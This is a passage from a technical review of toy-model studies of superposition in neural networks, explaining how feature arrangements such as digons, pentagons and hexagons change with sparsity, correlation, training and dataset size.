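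The sharp boundaries also depend on the architecture. Chaudhari and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts versions of these networks, in which a router sends each input to one of several small networks called experts. With two or more experts, the boundaries became more gradual. For some experts, neighbouring points on the diagram showed a mixture of dropped, shared and separate features at sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7. But every expert had as many hidden dimensions as the original network, so adding experts also added storage. For example, two experts with one dimension each can store two features without making them share a dimension. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the router from the effect of extra storage.

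### Abrupt and gradual changes

Scherlis and colleagues explain why a feature sometimes jumps from dropped to fully stored and sometimes gains space gradually. They treat the hidden dimensions as a limited resource to divide among the features, and ask how much the loss falls when a feature receives slightly more capacity, their name for feature dimensionality.

If each extra increment of capacity given to a feature is worth more than the last, the network should give one feature a whole dimension and another nothing. A small change in importance can then reverse which feature gets the dimension. If each increment is worth less than the last, the network should divide the capacity so that a little more would be equally valuable to every feature that shares it. In that case, a small change in importance shifts the division only slightly.

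Scherlis and colleagues use a quadratic model in which returns to capacity diminish at densities below 0.6 and increase at densities above it. For a network with one feature of importance V and others of importance 1, they derive the exact values of V below which the network drops that feature and above which it gives the feature a whole dimension. With six features in three dimensions and a density of 0.05, these limits are 0.09 and 2.3. Between them, the feature's capacity rises smoothly with V. At a density of 0.3, the range narrows to between 0.53 and 1.56. At 0.6, the two limits meet at V = 1, and at densities from 0.6 to 1 the feature jumps straight from dropped to fully stored as V increases.

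The diagram has a line of first-order changes that ends at a point, beyond which the change is continuous. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to a physical system with a second-order transition, although they doubt that the more detailed laws of physical critical points have a counterpart here.

The ReLU model behaves differently because its digons are efficient. Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This happened with six features in three dimensions, but not with six in five dimensions.

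A rough calculation explains the difference. In three dimensions, three digons hold all six features. To give the important feature its own dimension, the network must fit the other five into two dimensions, for example as a pentagon. At low density p, the pentagon adds about p/12 to the loss, a quarter of the loss from dropping a feature. In a digon, the errors of a feature with importance I add only Ip²/6. Giving the important feature its own dimension therefore reduces the loss only when I exceeds roughly 1/(2p), which is 50 at a density of 0.01. With five dimensions, the other five features fit into four, three with their own dimension and two in a digon. The important feature can then have its own dimension as soon as it is more important than the others.

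### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. With dense features, the networks stored only the five most important. At high sparsity, all the stored features shared dimensions, and positive overlaps and negative biases appeared.

The two-feature formula explains why sharing began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last. If the top five features each have their own dimension and the network adds the sixth opposite one of them, the new digon causes errors in both of its features. The loss is therefore lowest when feature 6 is paired with the least important of the five, feature 5. Feature 6 is 0.7 times as important as feature 5, so adding it there lowers the loss once the density is below 0.51. Pairing it with feature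 1 would lower the loss only at densities below 0.24.

Feature 7 then pairs with feature 4, and so on up the list. The thresholds for the successive pairs are 0.51, 0.37, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.07. The most important feature is the last to pair because errors in it add the most to the loss, and the feature available to pair with it has little importance.

Chaudhari and colleagues trained a similar network with six hidden dimensions at a density of 0.1. For that network, the same rule predicts four digons and two features on their own, which makes ten stored features and matches their count. This agreement is encouraging but covers only one setting, and the rule leaves out changes in length and bias. Digons are also the only shared arrangement it includes, so it cannot describe the sparsest networks, which store more than two features per dimension.

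Individual features enter abruptly, but they do so at many different thresholds, so a plot of the number of stored features can look fairly smooth. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained 100 separate networks of the original size, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999, and used each network's Gram matrix to measure how much its features overlapped. Each point in the results is a different network, as in the smaller diagrams.

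### A pentagon with one unusual feature

These changes all add or drop features, or alter which ones share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also tested what happens to a regular shape when one of its features becomes more or less frequent than the others. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each with a density of 0.05, which formed a regular pentagon. Then they trained new networks in which they changed one feature's density and kept the other four at 0.05.

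At first the pentagon only changed its proportions. When the unusual feature was more frequent, the other directions moved away from it, which reduces interference with the feature that is active most often. When it was rarer, the other directions moved closer. All five features were still present, and a small change in density produced a small change in the angles and lengths.

When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, at a density near 0.02, the best arrangement changed abruptly from storing all five features with some positive overlap to storing four with none. The rare feature's direction shrank to zero, and the other four features formed two digons at right angles. This changed the directions of the four common features relative to one another, which matters for anyone who uses those directions to interpret the network.

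The losses show why rarity favours the digons. If the rare feature has density q and the others have density p, the two full-length digons have a loss of

q/3 − q²/4 + 2p²/3

The first two terms come from dropping the rare feature and the last from the two digons. With p = 0.05, this loss falls from 0.018 at q = 0.05 to 0.008 at q = 0.02, mainly because errors on the rare feature occur less often. The pentagon's loss falls less because its four common features still interfere with one another. As q falls, the digons' loss therefore starts above the pentagon's and eventually drops below it.

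The rare feature's direction doesn't shrink gradually to zero. To see why, suppose we start from the two digons and give the fifth feature a very short direction of length ε. The readout multiplies by this direction again, so it recovers only a fraction ε² of the feature's value. At low density, this lowers the loss by about (2/3)ε²q. But every direction in the plane has a positive overlap with at least one of the four common features. The resulting false signals, in the fifth feature's readout and in its neighbours' readouts, raise the loss by at least (1/3)ε²(p + q).

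If q is smaller than p, the second amount is larger than the first. Giving the rare feature a tiny direction therefore makes the network worse, even at densities where a full pentagon would make it better. In the terms of Scherlis and colleagues, the first small amount of capacity given to the rare feature has a negative return, so the network has to either store the feature with a substantial direction or leave it out.

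### Runs that end in the worse arrangement

The same calculation means that two digons are a local minimum when the fifth feature is rarer than the others. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, cannot easily get from there to the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found that it had trouble moving between the two arrangements. Some networks ended up with digons when a pentagon would have had a lower loss, and others ended up with a pentagon when digons would have had a lower loss.

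Elhage and colleagues plotted the final loss of every run against the density of the unusual feature, including the runs that had reached the worse arrangement. The points fell on two curves, one for pentagons and one for digons, which crossed where the best arrangement changed. The worse runs show how each curve continues beyond the crossing, which is direct evidence for a first-order change. The best networks alone would have shown only a kink in the lowest loss.

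To find the best arrangement at each density, they trained several networks separately and kept the best one. The result therefore does not describe how a single network would respond if its data changed slowly. Such a network might keep its pentagon well past the crossing, or never change at all.

Keeping the best of several runs doesn't help if all of them stop too early. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a first sweep used 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have had its own dimension. Yet 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. The networks had not finished training, because very sparse features appear in few training batches and their weights improve slowly. An experimenter who gives every network the same number of training steps could mistake this for a phase change caused by sparsity. Training a network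 with enough dimensions for all its features is a simple check, because any superposition it shows at high sparsity must come from the training.

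## How correlations between features change the arrangement

The features in these experiments were independent, but features of real data rarely are. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, where fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do corners, windows and doors. Correlations matter because a digon's errors come from inputs where both its features are active. Correlated features can be active together far more often than independent ones, while mutually exclusive features are never active together.

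### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues tested both extremes of correlation. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes the features either all zero or all active, but each active feature takes its own value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, all features are zero with probability S, and otherwise exactly one, chosen at random, is active.

The features in a correlated set are active at the same times, but their values are independent, so they are only partly correlated. At a density of 5%, the correlation between two of them is about 0.74. It falls as density rises and reaches zero at a density of 1, because the features are then always active and only their values vary.

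Two correlated pairs of features can form two digons in two hidden dimensions. The trained networks placed the two features of each pair at right angles, so each digon joined features from different pairs. By the digon formula, the total loss would be 2p/3 if correlated partners shared a digon, because both would be active whenever either was. With partners at right angles, errors occur only when both pairs are active, so the loss is 2p²/3, which is 20 times lower at a density of 5%.

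The two features in an anticorrelated pair instead pointed in opposite directions. If two features are never active together, they can share a digon without any error, however dense they are. Larger sets of mutually exclusive features can likewise share dimensions. Three can form a triangle and be recovered exactly, because a triangle causes errors only when more than one of its features is active. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) builds a toy model from several mutually exclusive groups. Features in different groups are independent, so the hidden layer can combine several active features, with at most one from each group.

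The tendency towards right angles also appeared in a larger network, with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The 20 features could not all be perpendicular, but within each set they nearly were. An input that activates only one set therefore causes almost no interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that, if real networks behave similarly, researchers could use simple methods such as principal component analysis on a narrow range of inputs. They warn that this would not be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

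### Three pairs in two dimensions

With three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the networks formed a regular hexagon, with the features in each pair adjacent. Six independent features do not form a hexagon. If the features in every correlated pair were at right angles, some features from different pairs would be within 60° of each other.

A positive overlap between partners is tolerable because they are always active together. The overlap distorts their values, but it cannot produce a false signal in an inactive partner. If the partners pointed in opposite directions, equal values would cancel and the pair would look inactive. In a hexagon with a squared length of 0.8 and a bias of −0.1, the readout explains about 80% of the variation in each partner's value when only their pair is active. False signals in the other pairs are small because wherever one partner has a positive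 overlap with a feature from another pair, the other partner has a negative one.

As density rose, the pairs merged one after another. Elhage and colleagues give these approximate ranges:

| Density | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, with no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

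In a merged pair, features a and b have the same direction, so the model stores their shared component, (a + b)/√2, and loses their difference, (a − b)/√2. The shared component has a variance of 7p/12 − p²/2, and the difference has a variance of p/12. At a density of p = 5%, the shared component's variance is almost seven times as large, so storing it alone saves space and loses little of the pair's variation.

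When a correlated pair has a single dimension that it shares with no other features, merging the two features gives a loss of p/12. Dropping one feature gives p/3 − p²/4, and putting the two in a digon gives p/3. Merging therefore gives the lowest loss at every density p below 1.

Merging two features loses the difference between their values. The inputs (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) all produce the same hidden layer, so the output is 0.5 for both features. The network still represents whether the pair is active and how large the sum is, but no readout can recover which feature is larger. On the training data, merging never makes the network output an absent feature, because the two features always appear together. But if ears appeared without fur, a network that had merged them would output both at half strength.

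Pairs are more likely to merge at higher densities because several pairs are active at once more often. This happens on 0.7% of inputs at a density of 0.05 and on 16% at 0.25. With one pair active, the hexagon described above has about half the loss of three merged pairs in a triangle. With two or three pairs active, the model has to represent four or six values with two hidden numbers, and losing the small differences within pairs adds the least to the loss. Even the three shared components overlap in two dimensions. They all have the same variance, so principal component analysis does not favour any of them.

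Features can also merge without being correlated, as in McGrath's "confused feature" solution. When features are correlated, though, merging is useful at much lower densities, where independent features would form a digon. Elhage and colleagues conclude that principal component analysis and superposition are complementary strategies. Superposition is favoured as features become sparser and principal component analysis as they become more correlated, and networks mix the two when features are both sparse and correlated.

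The evidence for a jump is weaker here than for the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues did not plot loss curves comparing these arrangements, so the experiment does not establish whether two partners come together suddenly or gradually as density rises. Some networks also merged a pair when the hexagon would have had a lower loss, which the team attributed to failed optimisation.

### When interference helps

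Side-by-side and merged features show that a positive overlap can be preferable to a negative one. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also supply part of the correct answer, and they call this constructive interference.

Suppose two features always have equal values and W = [0.71, 0.71]. For the input (0.6, 0.6), the readout of the first feature receives 0.3 from the feature itself and 0.3 from its partner. These add up to 0.6, the correct value, and without the interference from the partner the output would be half that.

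The same thing happens with many features if their values vary along no more than m independent directions. A linear network with m hidden dimensions can then reproduce the data exactly, apart from a constant that the biases supply. For feature i, the signal is ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ, so the interference must make up the rest:

Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ, with the sum running over all j other than i

Real data do not meet this condition exactly, but a few principal components often account for much of their variance. Interference then has a useful part and an error from the variance that the m components miss.

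Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. When a ReLU has to filter out interference, each stored feature needs a direction of length close to 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly n, the number of features. When the network instead projects the data onto m principal components, the squared weights add up to m, which is a tenth as much for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours constructive interference. A tight bottleneck, where m is far smaller than n, also favours it, because the network has too little room to separate most features but can still capture the main ways they vary together.

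### From a circle to digons

Prieto and colleagues tested how the two strategies compete, using 12 on-or-off features representing the months. To generate a sample, they chose one of the 12 months, arranged on a circle, picked a point near it, and made each month more likely to be active the closer it was to that point. With the settings they list, the chosen month is active in 95% of samples, a month two steps away in 62% and the opposite month in 0.1%. Each month is active in about 36% of samples overall, but two opposite months are active together in only 0.5%.

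They then trained networks with different numbers of hidden dimensions, with and without a ReLU. The networks without a ReLU, which are linear, kept the leading principal components. The top two components are the cosine and sine of a month's position in the year. Together they account for about 65% of the variance and place the 12 feature directions in a circle.

Below six dimensions, the ReLU network also kept this circular structure. From six to ten dimensions, it formed digons. At 12 dimensions, where every feature can have its own dimension, the Gram matrix approached the identity and the circle disappeared.

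Digons need at least six dimensions to hold all 12 features. The table below compares the average squared error of the two strategies. The errors are calculated from the listed settings, assuming that each digon joins opposite months and that the network outputs the average value for any month that doesn't fit.

| Dimensions | Leading principal components | Digons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
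| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

With few dimensions, digons have a higher error than principal components because they store only some of the months. With six dimensions, digons have almost no error because opposite months rarely occur together. At five dimensions, the calculated error is slightly lower for digons, but the trained network still had the circular structure. This mismatch may arise because the figures for principal components leave out the ReLU, which would reduce their error by removing negative outputs.

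The data were the same at every width, but the relations between the feature directions changed. In a two-dimensional circle, January overlaps strongly with February. In six perpendicular digons of opposite months, it is at right angles to February and overlaps only with July. The similarity between neighbouring months in the narrow network therefore does not carry over to the wider one, even though the wider one recovers the months much better.

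Prieto and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the test with features whose correlations followed a figure of eight or a sphere instead of a circle. With hidden layers of two and three dimensions, the linear and ReLU networks had similar Gram matrices. In larger hidden layers the matrices diverged, as the ReLU networks began to filter interference.

### Words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to get more realistic correlations. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature was 1 if its word appeared in them and 0 otherwise. This gave the researchers correlations from real text while they still knew every feature exactly. They trained the usual ReLU network on about 1.6 million of these samples.

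With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions. Verbs, proper names and sports terms formed clusters, and the science cluster contained smaller ones for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened as the hidden layer grew to 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights.

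Words can cluster even when the network stores them poorly. Clusters remained even among words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance. A network can learn that a word behaves like other medical terms before it has the capacity to distinguish that word from them.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the 12 months formed a circle in the plane of their top two principal components. The months' correlations in the text have the same circular pattern. January occurs more often with February and December than with August. A linear readout explained 98% of the months' variance even though no two months were at right angles, compared with at most half for a digon of independent features.

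*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains where the circle comes from. The paper studies word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that simple models learn from how often pairs of words occur together. It proves that if how often two months occur together, adjusted for how common each word is, depends only on the time between them, the components of their embeddings are sines and cosines of the time of year. The slowest sine and cosine trace the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one among major and minor chords that produces the circle of fifths.

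The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months. Many other words depend on the season, and their correlations with the months carry the same information. The arrangement of a group of features can depend on correlations with features outside the group, and a toy model containing only the 12 months would leave those correlations out.

Circles can also form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that the inputs were uncorrelated. The numbers still formed circles, because the network represented them by the sines and cosines it needed for the calculation. To attribute a circle to constructive interference, one therefore has to check that its features have circular correlations in the data.

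### What remains of the older account

The word experiments show that interference between correlated features can make the network's output more accurate, whereas the older account treats interference as noise that the network keeps small through its geometry and filters out with the ReLU. On its own, "Christmas" produced an output of about 0.2 instead of 1. In real text, words such as "December" raised that output, and interference made it more accurate in 81% of the validation samples containing "Christmas". The names of the Beatles depended even more on context. The network recovered almost nothing when one of these names appeared alone, but explained more than half of each name's variance in real text.

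Filtering still matters in these cases. When "December" appears without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU reduce the false signal for "Christmas". The network effectively combines evidence from "Christmas" itself with evidence from the words that usually appear with it. When those words are absent, the same bias weakens the output for "Christmas", and the network can miss it.

How much a network relies on each mechanism varies from word to word. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. They used a lenient threshold for recovery, half the variance or a similar score. When each sample combined more text, fewer principal components accounted for most of the variance, so a linear readout could reproduce a larger share of the network's output.

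Shi and colleagues caution that the arrangement depends on the rest of the data's distribution and the training objective as well as on correlation. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when constructive interference or filtering dominates, but their experiments show that one network can use both and that different groups of features change arrangement at different hidden-layer widths. As they widened the hidden layer, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the Roman numerals I to X, which are rarer in the text, still had an ordered structure.

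## Jumps during training and as data grows

The experiments on sparsity, importance and correlation compared networks trained separately on different data. A single network can also jump between arrangements while it trains, even though the best arrangement stays the same. A larger training set can change which arrangement the evidence favours, or even whether the network stores features at all.

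### Features that swap places

Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality Dᵢ of every feature while training one of their larger networks, in which all features were equally important and equally sparse. The network ended with its features in digons, but some dimensionalities jumped from one value to another during training instead of moving smoothly towards 1/2, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

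The limit on total capacity may explain the swaps. Once a network uses nearly all of its capacity, one feature can gain a larger share only if others lose some.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. They showed the jumps in one run that they selected, so the experiment doesn't establish how common they are.

### Six features on the way to an octahedron

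Their second example had only three hidden dimensions, so they could draw the feature directions throughout training. Its six features formed two correlated sets of three. Training went through several distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and matching a simple geometric change.

The network first learned a linear solution, as in principal component analysis. At a density of 5%, the shared component of each set has a variance of about 0.040, while any component that distinguishes features within a set has a variance of 0.004. A network that learns the largest components first will therefore start by giving the three features in a set similar directions, which later split apart.

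The final shape was an octahedron, which is three perpendicular digons. Each digon joined two features from different sets, so the three features within a set were at right angles to one another. By the digon formula, this arrangement has a loss of p², or 0.0025 at a density of 5%. If two of the three digons each joined two features from the same set, the loss would be 2p/3 + p²/3, or 0.034.

Some networks moved directly into an antiprism, which for six features is a pair of parallel triangles with one turned by 60°. Others organised their features into opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues think the route a network takes depends on which shape is closest when the preceding stage ends, and they describe the octahedron as a strong attractor. They also cite earlier proofs that two-layer networks learn a linear approximation first, although their data do not exactly meet the proofs' assumptions.

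### Regular polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues studied six features in two dimensions to explain why training lingers at certain shapes. They simplified the inputs so that the loss could be calculated exactly. Each input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the limit of extreme sparsity, with the empty inputs left out.

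They looked for critical points, which are weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so it slows down near a critical point and the loss curve flattens into a plateau.

Regular polygons are natural candidates for critical points because of their symmetry. At each corner, the sideways effects of the left and right neighbours cancel, so the gradient can only change the lengths and biases. One combination of length and bias makes the rest of the gradient zero too. Chen and colleagues proved that polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, with any remaining features dropped. For six features, they catalogued 18 families of critical points, most of them variants of the square.

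| Shape | Length of each direction | Bias | Error per stored feature | Features dropped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.1111 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.0475 | 1 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.1446 | 0 | 0.0482 |

The square is the pair of perpendicular digons from earlier sections. The error column is scaled so that a dropped feature with an output of zero has an error of 1. Such a feature is active on one input in six, and its squared value averages 1/3 when active, so it adds 1/18 to the loss. The loss is therefore the total error divided by 18.

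For a stored feature with direction length l and a negative bias b, the error in its own value is

(1 − l²)² − 3(1 − l²)b + 3b² + b³/l⁴ + b³/l²

Each neighbour with a positive overlap u larger than −b adds a false signal, with an error of

(u + b)³/u

In the pentagon, l² is 1.370 and the overlap with each of the two neighbours is 0.423. The first formula gives 0.0342, and the two neighbours add 0.0066 each, for a total of 0.0475. Five stored features and one dropped feature then give

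(5 × 0.0475 + 1)/18 = 0.0687

The hexagon reproduces each feature with about three times as much error as the pentagon does. Its loss is still lower, because its six errors of 0.1446 add up to 0.87, while the pentagon's total is 1.24.

If the model instead outputs the dropped feature's average value, 1/12, on every input, the feature's error falls from 1 to 0.875 and the pentagon's loss falls to 0.0618. Chen and colleagues treat this variant as a separate critical point.

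### Counting the free directions

An arrangement's loss only partly determines how easy it is to find. Some arrangements require precise values for every weight, while others leave several weights free. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. A lower λ means that more weight settings near the solution do equally well. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that λ comes from, treats such solutions as simpler.

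For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has two weights and a bias for each of its six features, or 18 parameters in total. Rotating the whole arrangement leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can rise in at most 17 independent directions. For the hexagon it rises in all 17, so λ is 8.5.

In the pentagon, the sixth feature has a negative bias and its output is always zero. Its bias can therefore become more negative without any effect, and its vector can have any angle and any sufficiently short length. These three free numbers leave 14 directions in which the loss rises, so λ is 7. If the sixth feature instead has a constant output of 1/12, its vector must be zero and its bias must be exactly 1/12, so λ goes back up to 8.5.

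The count is harder for the square because its biases are exactly zero and its perpendicular directions have zero overlap, so a small change can switch a ReLU on or off. The loss is therefore not smooth there. Chen and colleagues relied on numerical estimates for most variants of the square.

### How more data can favour another polygon

The learning coefficient matters when we ask which weights are plausible given a limited number of examples. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible weight setting. It starts from a prior distribution, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight and bias, and updates it using N training examples. The result is the posterior distribution, which is proportional to

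prior × exp(−N × average loss on the examples)

An arrangement's share of the posterior depends on both its loss and the volume of nearby weights that do almost as well. As N grows, the plausible range in each direction where the loss rises shrinks like 1/√N. With 17 such directions the volume shrinks like 1/N⁸·⁵, and with 14 it shrinks like 1/N⁷. Taking the negative logarithm of the share gives the free energy

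F ≈ N L + λ log N + c

Here L is the loss of the arrangement, and c collects terms that change little with N. The arrangement with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior. With few examples, the difference in λ log N can outweigh the difference in loss, which favours simpler arrangements. As N increases, N L grows faster than λ log N, so an arrangement with a lower loss eventually has the lower free energy.

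For the constant c, Chen and colleagues used the main contribution from the prior, half the sum of the squared weights and biases. This is about 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, which has longer directions and larger biases. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055 N = 1.5 log N + 2.75

The solution is N ≈ 601. Below that, the pentagon is more probable despite its higher loss, and above it, the hexagon is more probable. Without the constants, the crossing would be at about 445, so the prior considerably affects the prediction.

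Two curves cross here, as in a first-order phase change, but the change is not perfectly sharp with a finite number of examples. By the same formula, the pentagon is about six times as probable as the hexagon at 500 examples and about one-sixth as probable at 700.

### Testing the prediction by sampling

The free energy formula is exact only as N goes to infinity, so a prediction at N = 601 needs testing experimentally. Chen and colleagues drew weight settings from the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each. They classified each network by the number of corners its feature directions formed and the number of positive biases.

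The most common shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. The calculation uses the full squared error, but the probability model in the paper has half the squared error in its exponent. With the factor of one half, the predicted change would be near 1,300 examples. The experimental result suggests that the sampler used the full error, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who repeats the test.

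The method works only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, many sampled networks were far from any known critical point, which made the classification unreliable. At 4,000 examples, the chains got stuck near their starting points. Most began near the pentagon whose sixth feature has a constant output, and only one of these reached the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues also checked two smaller cases. With four features, the square has a loss of zero, and it dominated at every sample size, as the theory predicts. With five features, the pentagon replaced the square as the number of examples grew.

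### What gradient descent did

The posterior describes which weights are plausible, while training follows one path through them. To see which shapes appear along that path, Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20, for 4,500 passes through the data. They started each network near a square, with small random changes, because training from there was more likely to pass through several high-loss critical points.

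The loss curves had plateaus at the values calculated for known critical points, with rapid drops between them. In many of the starting squares, one or more corners had such a large negative bias that their outputs were always zero, so the network recovered fewer than four features at first. The table lists the observed sequences of plateaus, with losses calculated from the paper's formula.

| Features recovered at each plateau | Loss at each plateau |
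|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 |
| 1, 2 | 0.271, 0.222 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 |
| 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0.153, 0.104, 0.069, 0.062 |

Every drop added one recovered feature except the last step of the last sequence, where the pentagon stayed in place and the sixth feature acquired its constant output. The step from four features to five turns a square into a pentagon. The reverse change, from pentagon to square, happens when the fifth feature is rare enough.

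Chen and colleagues also estimated the local learning coefficient during training by sampling weights close to the current ones. The estimate jumped upwards at each transition as the loss dropped. At its standard settings, the estimator gave negative values for the squares with the most free weights, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. They still considered the estimates correctly ordered, with lower values for less constrained squares.

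Only about a quarter of the 30 runs in this experiment changed from one arrangement to another. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from weights sampled from the posterior at 100 examples. These runs also spent most of their time on plateaus at known critical points.

The loss formula suggests why a network can stay on a plateau for so long. Suppose a dropped feature has a constant output of 1/12, and we give it a short direction of length ε while holding all other weights fixed. The feature's own signal improves, but it also picks up false signals from the stored features. The total error rises by about 1.25ε² at the square and 1.7ε² at the pentagon, in the units of the first table. To leave the plateau, the network has to change other weights at the same time or be pushed off by the randomness of small batches.

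No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 training examples, well above the crossing at 601. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may have a low probability at each training step, and that, in general, high barriers can separate two arrangements. The rise in loss near the pentagon fits this explanation but isn't sufficient by itself, since several runs got past a similar rise near the square.

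### Does a jump in training have a Bayesian counterpart?

Both the posterior and gradient descent favour the neighbourhoods of critical points, so they involve the same polygons. The transitions between those polygons need not match, because adding examples and taking training steps are different processes. Chen and colleagues proposed a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: for every transition in training from one arrangement to another, there should be a sample size at which the second overtakes the first in posterior probability.

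Under the hypothesis, a jump between two arrangements during training can match a crossing in their probabilities as data grows even if neither is the most probable overall. The crossing also does not have to occur at the sample size used in training. For example, some runs trained on 1,000 examples moved from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant sixth output. By the free energy formula, the second becomes more probable than the first at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon is already far more probable than either.

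Ignoring the constants, a jump in training can match a crossing in free energy only if the learning coefficient rises, because training moves to a lower loss. If both the loss and the learning coefficient fell, the second arrangement would have the lower free energy at every sample size, so there would be no crossing.

Every transition they found in training came with a rise in the estimated coefficient. When they included the constants, their analysis supported a Bayesian counterpart for all but two of these transitions. The result was inconclusive for those two, both of which were changes from one recovered feature to two. The predicted crossings for these two occur at small sample sizes, where the formula is least reliable and small errors in λ or c can remove the crossing altogether.

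The theory also predicts that, if the constants are again ignored, the increase in λ divided by the drop in loss grows from one transition to the next. This ratio is about 56 from the square to the pentagon and about 216 from the plain pentagon to the one with a constant output, so the order of these transitions matches the prediction.

This evidence is weaker than the number of matches suggests. In almost every transition, the model stored another feature, which usually fixes weights that were free before. That makes a rise in λ hard to avoid, whether or not gradient descent has any deeper relation to the posterior. A better test would use a system in which training can lower the loss by moving to a simpler solution.

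### The missing hexagon

The hexagon's low loss seems to conflict with a remark by Elhage and colleagues that three correlated pairs of features form a hexagon but six independent features do not. They gave no density for the independent case and did not compare losses, so the reason for the apparent conflict is uncertain.

One possible explanation is that their inputs could have several active features. The hexagon achieves its low loss with long directions and large negative biases, which work well when only one feature is active. If two neighbouring features are fully active, the hexagon in the table outputs 2.0 for each instead of 1, while the pentagon outputs 1.5 and the square exactly 1. As density rises, such inputs become more common and the hexagon loses its advantage.

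That cannot be the whole explanation at very high sparsity. When the density is close to zero, almost every non-empty input has one active feature, as in the calculation by Chen and colleagues, so the hexagon must have a lower loss than the square or the pentagon.

Failed optimisation could explain the rest. Gradient descent also failed to reach the hexagon in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and two-dimensional networks are unusually hard to optimise. Training many networks at several low densities, with some starting from a hexagon, would show how much each explanation contributes.

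### Storing examples instead of features

Chen and colleagues used hundreds of examples for six features, so each feature had appeared about 100 times by the time the hexagon became dominant. With far fewer examples per feature, a network may not learn the features at all. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features with a density of 0.001 and a hidden layer of two dimensions. They varied the number of training examples, T, and scaled every example to length 1.

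With small training sets, the feature directions were scattered and formed no recognisable polygon. But the hidden-layer points for the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had stored the examples in superposition, as if each were a feature.

To measure this, they extended feature dimensionality to examples. If hᵢ is the hidden-layer point of example i and ĥᵢ is the same point rescaled to length 1, its dimensionality is

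‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

For a regular polygon in two dimensions, this equals 2/T, and the networks trained on small datasets matched it.

Examples can share dimensions even more easily than sparse features do, because the network only ever processes one at a time. Two examples also rarely have an active feature in common. Each has about ten active features out of 10,000, so a given pair shares one about 1% of the time. If no examples shared any features, a polygon could reproduce all of them exactly with a squared length of

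1/(1 − cos(360°/T))

and suitable biases. This is the same calculation that gave a squared length of 1.45 for a pentagon of fully active features. For 30 examples the squared length is already 46, and it keeps growing with T. Henighan and colleagues note that the network could store any number of perpendicular examples if its numbers had unlimited precision. In their experiments, the lengths peaked at around 30 examples and later fell.

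With large training sets, the network stored five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignored the others. Each of the five had a dimensionality somewhat below 2/5 because the other 9,995 features still had small vectors that overlapped with it.

Between these two regimes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean shape, and the loss on new data rose before it fell again. This pattern, called double descent, means that adding training examples can temporarily make a network worse. Every input has length 1, so always outputting zero would give a loss of 1. The loss in the middle range reached about 1.01, which is slightly worse.

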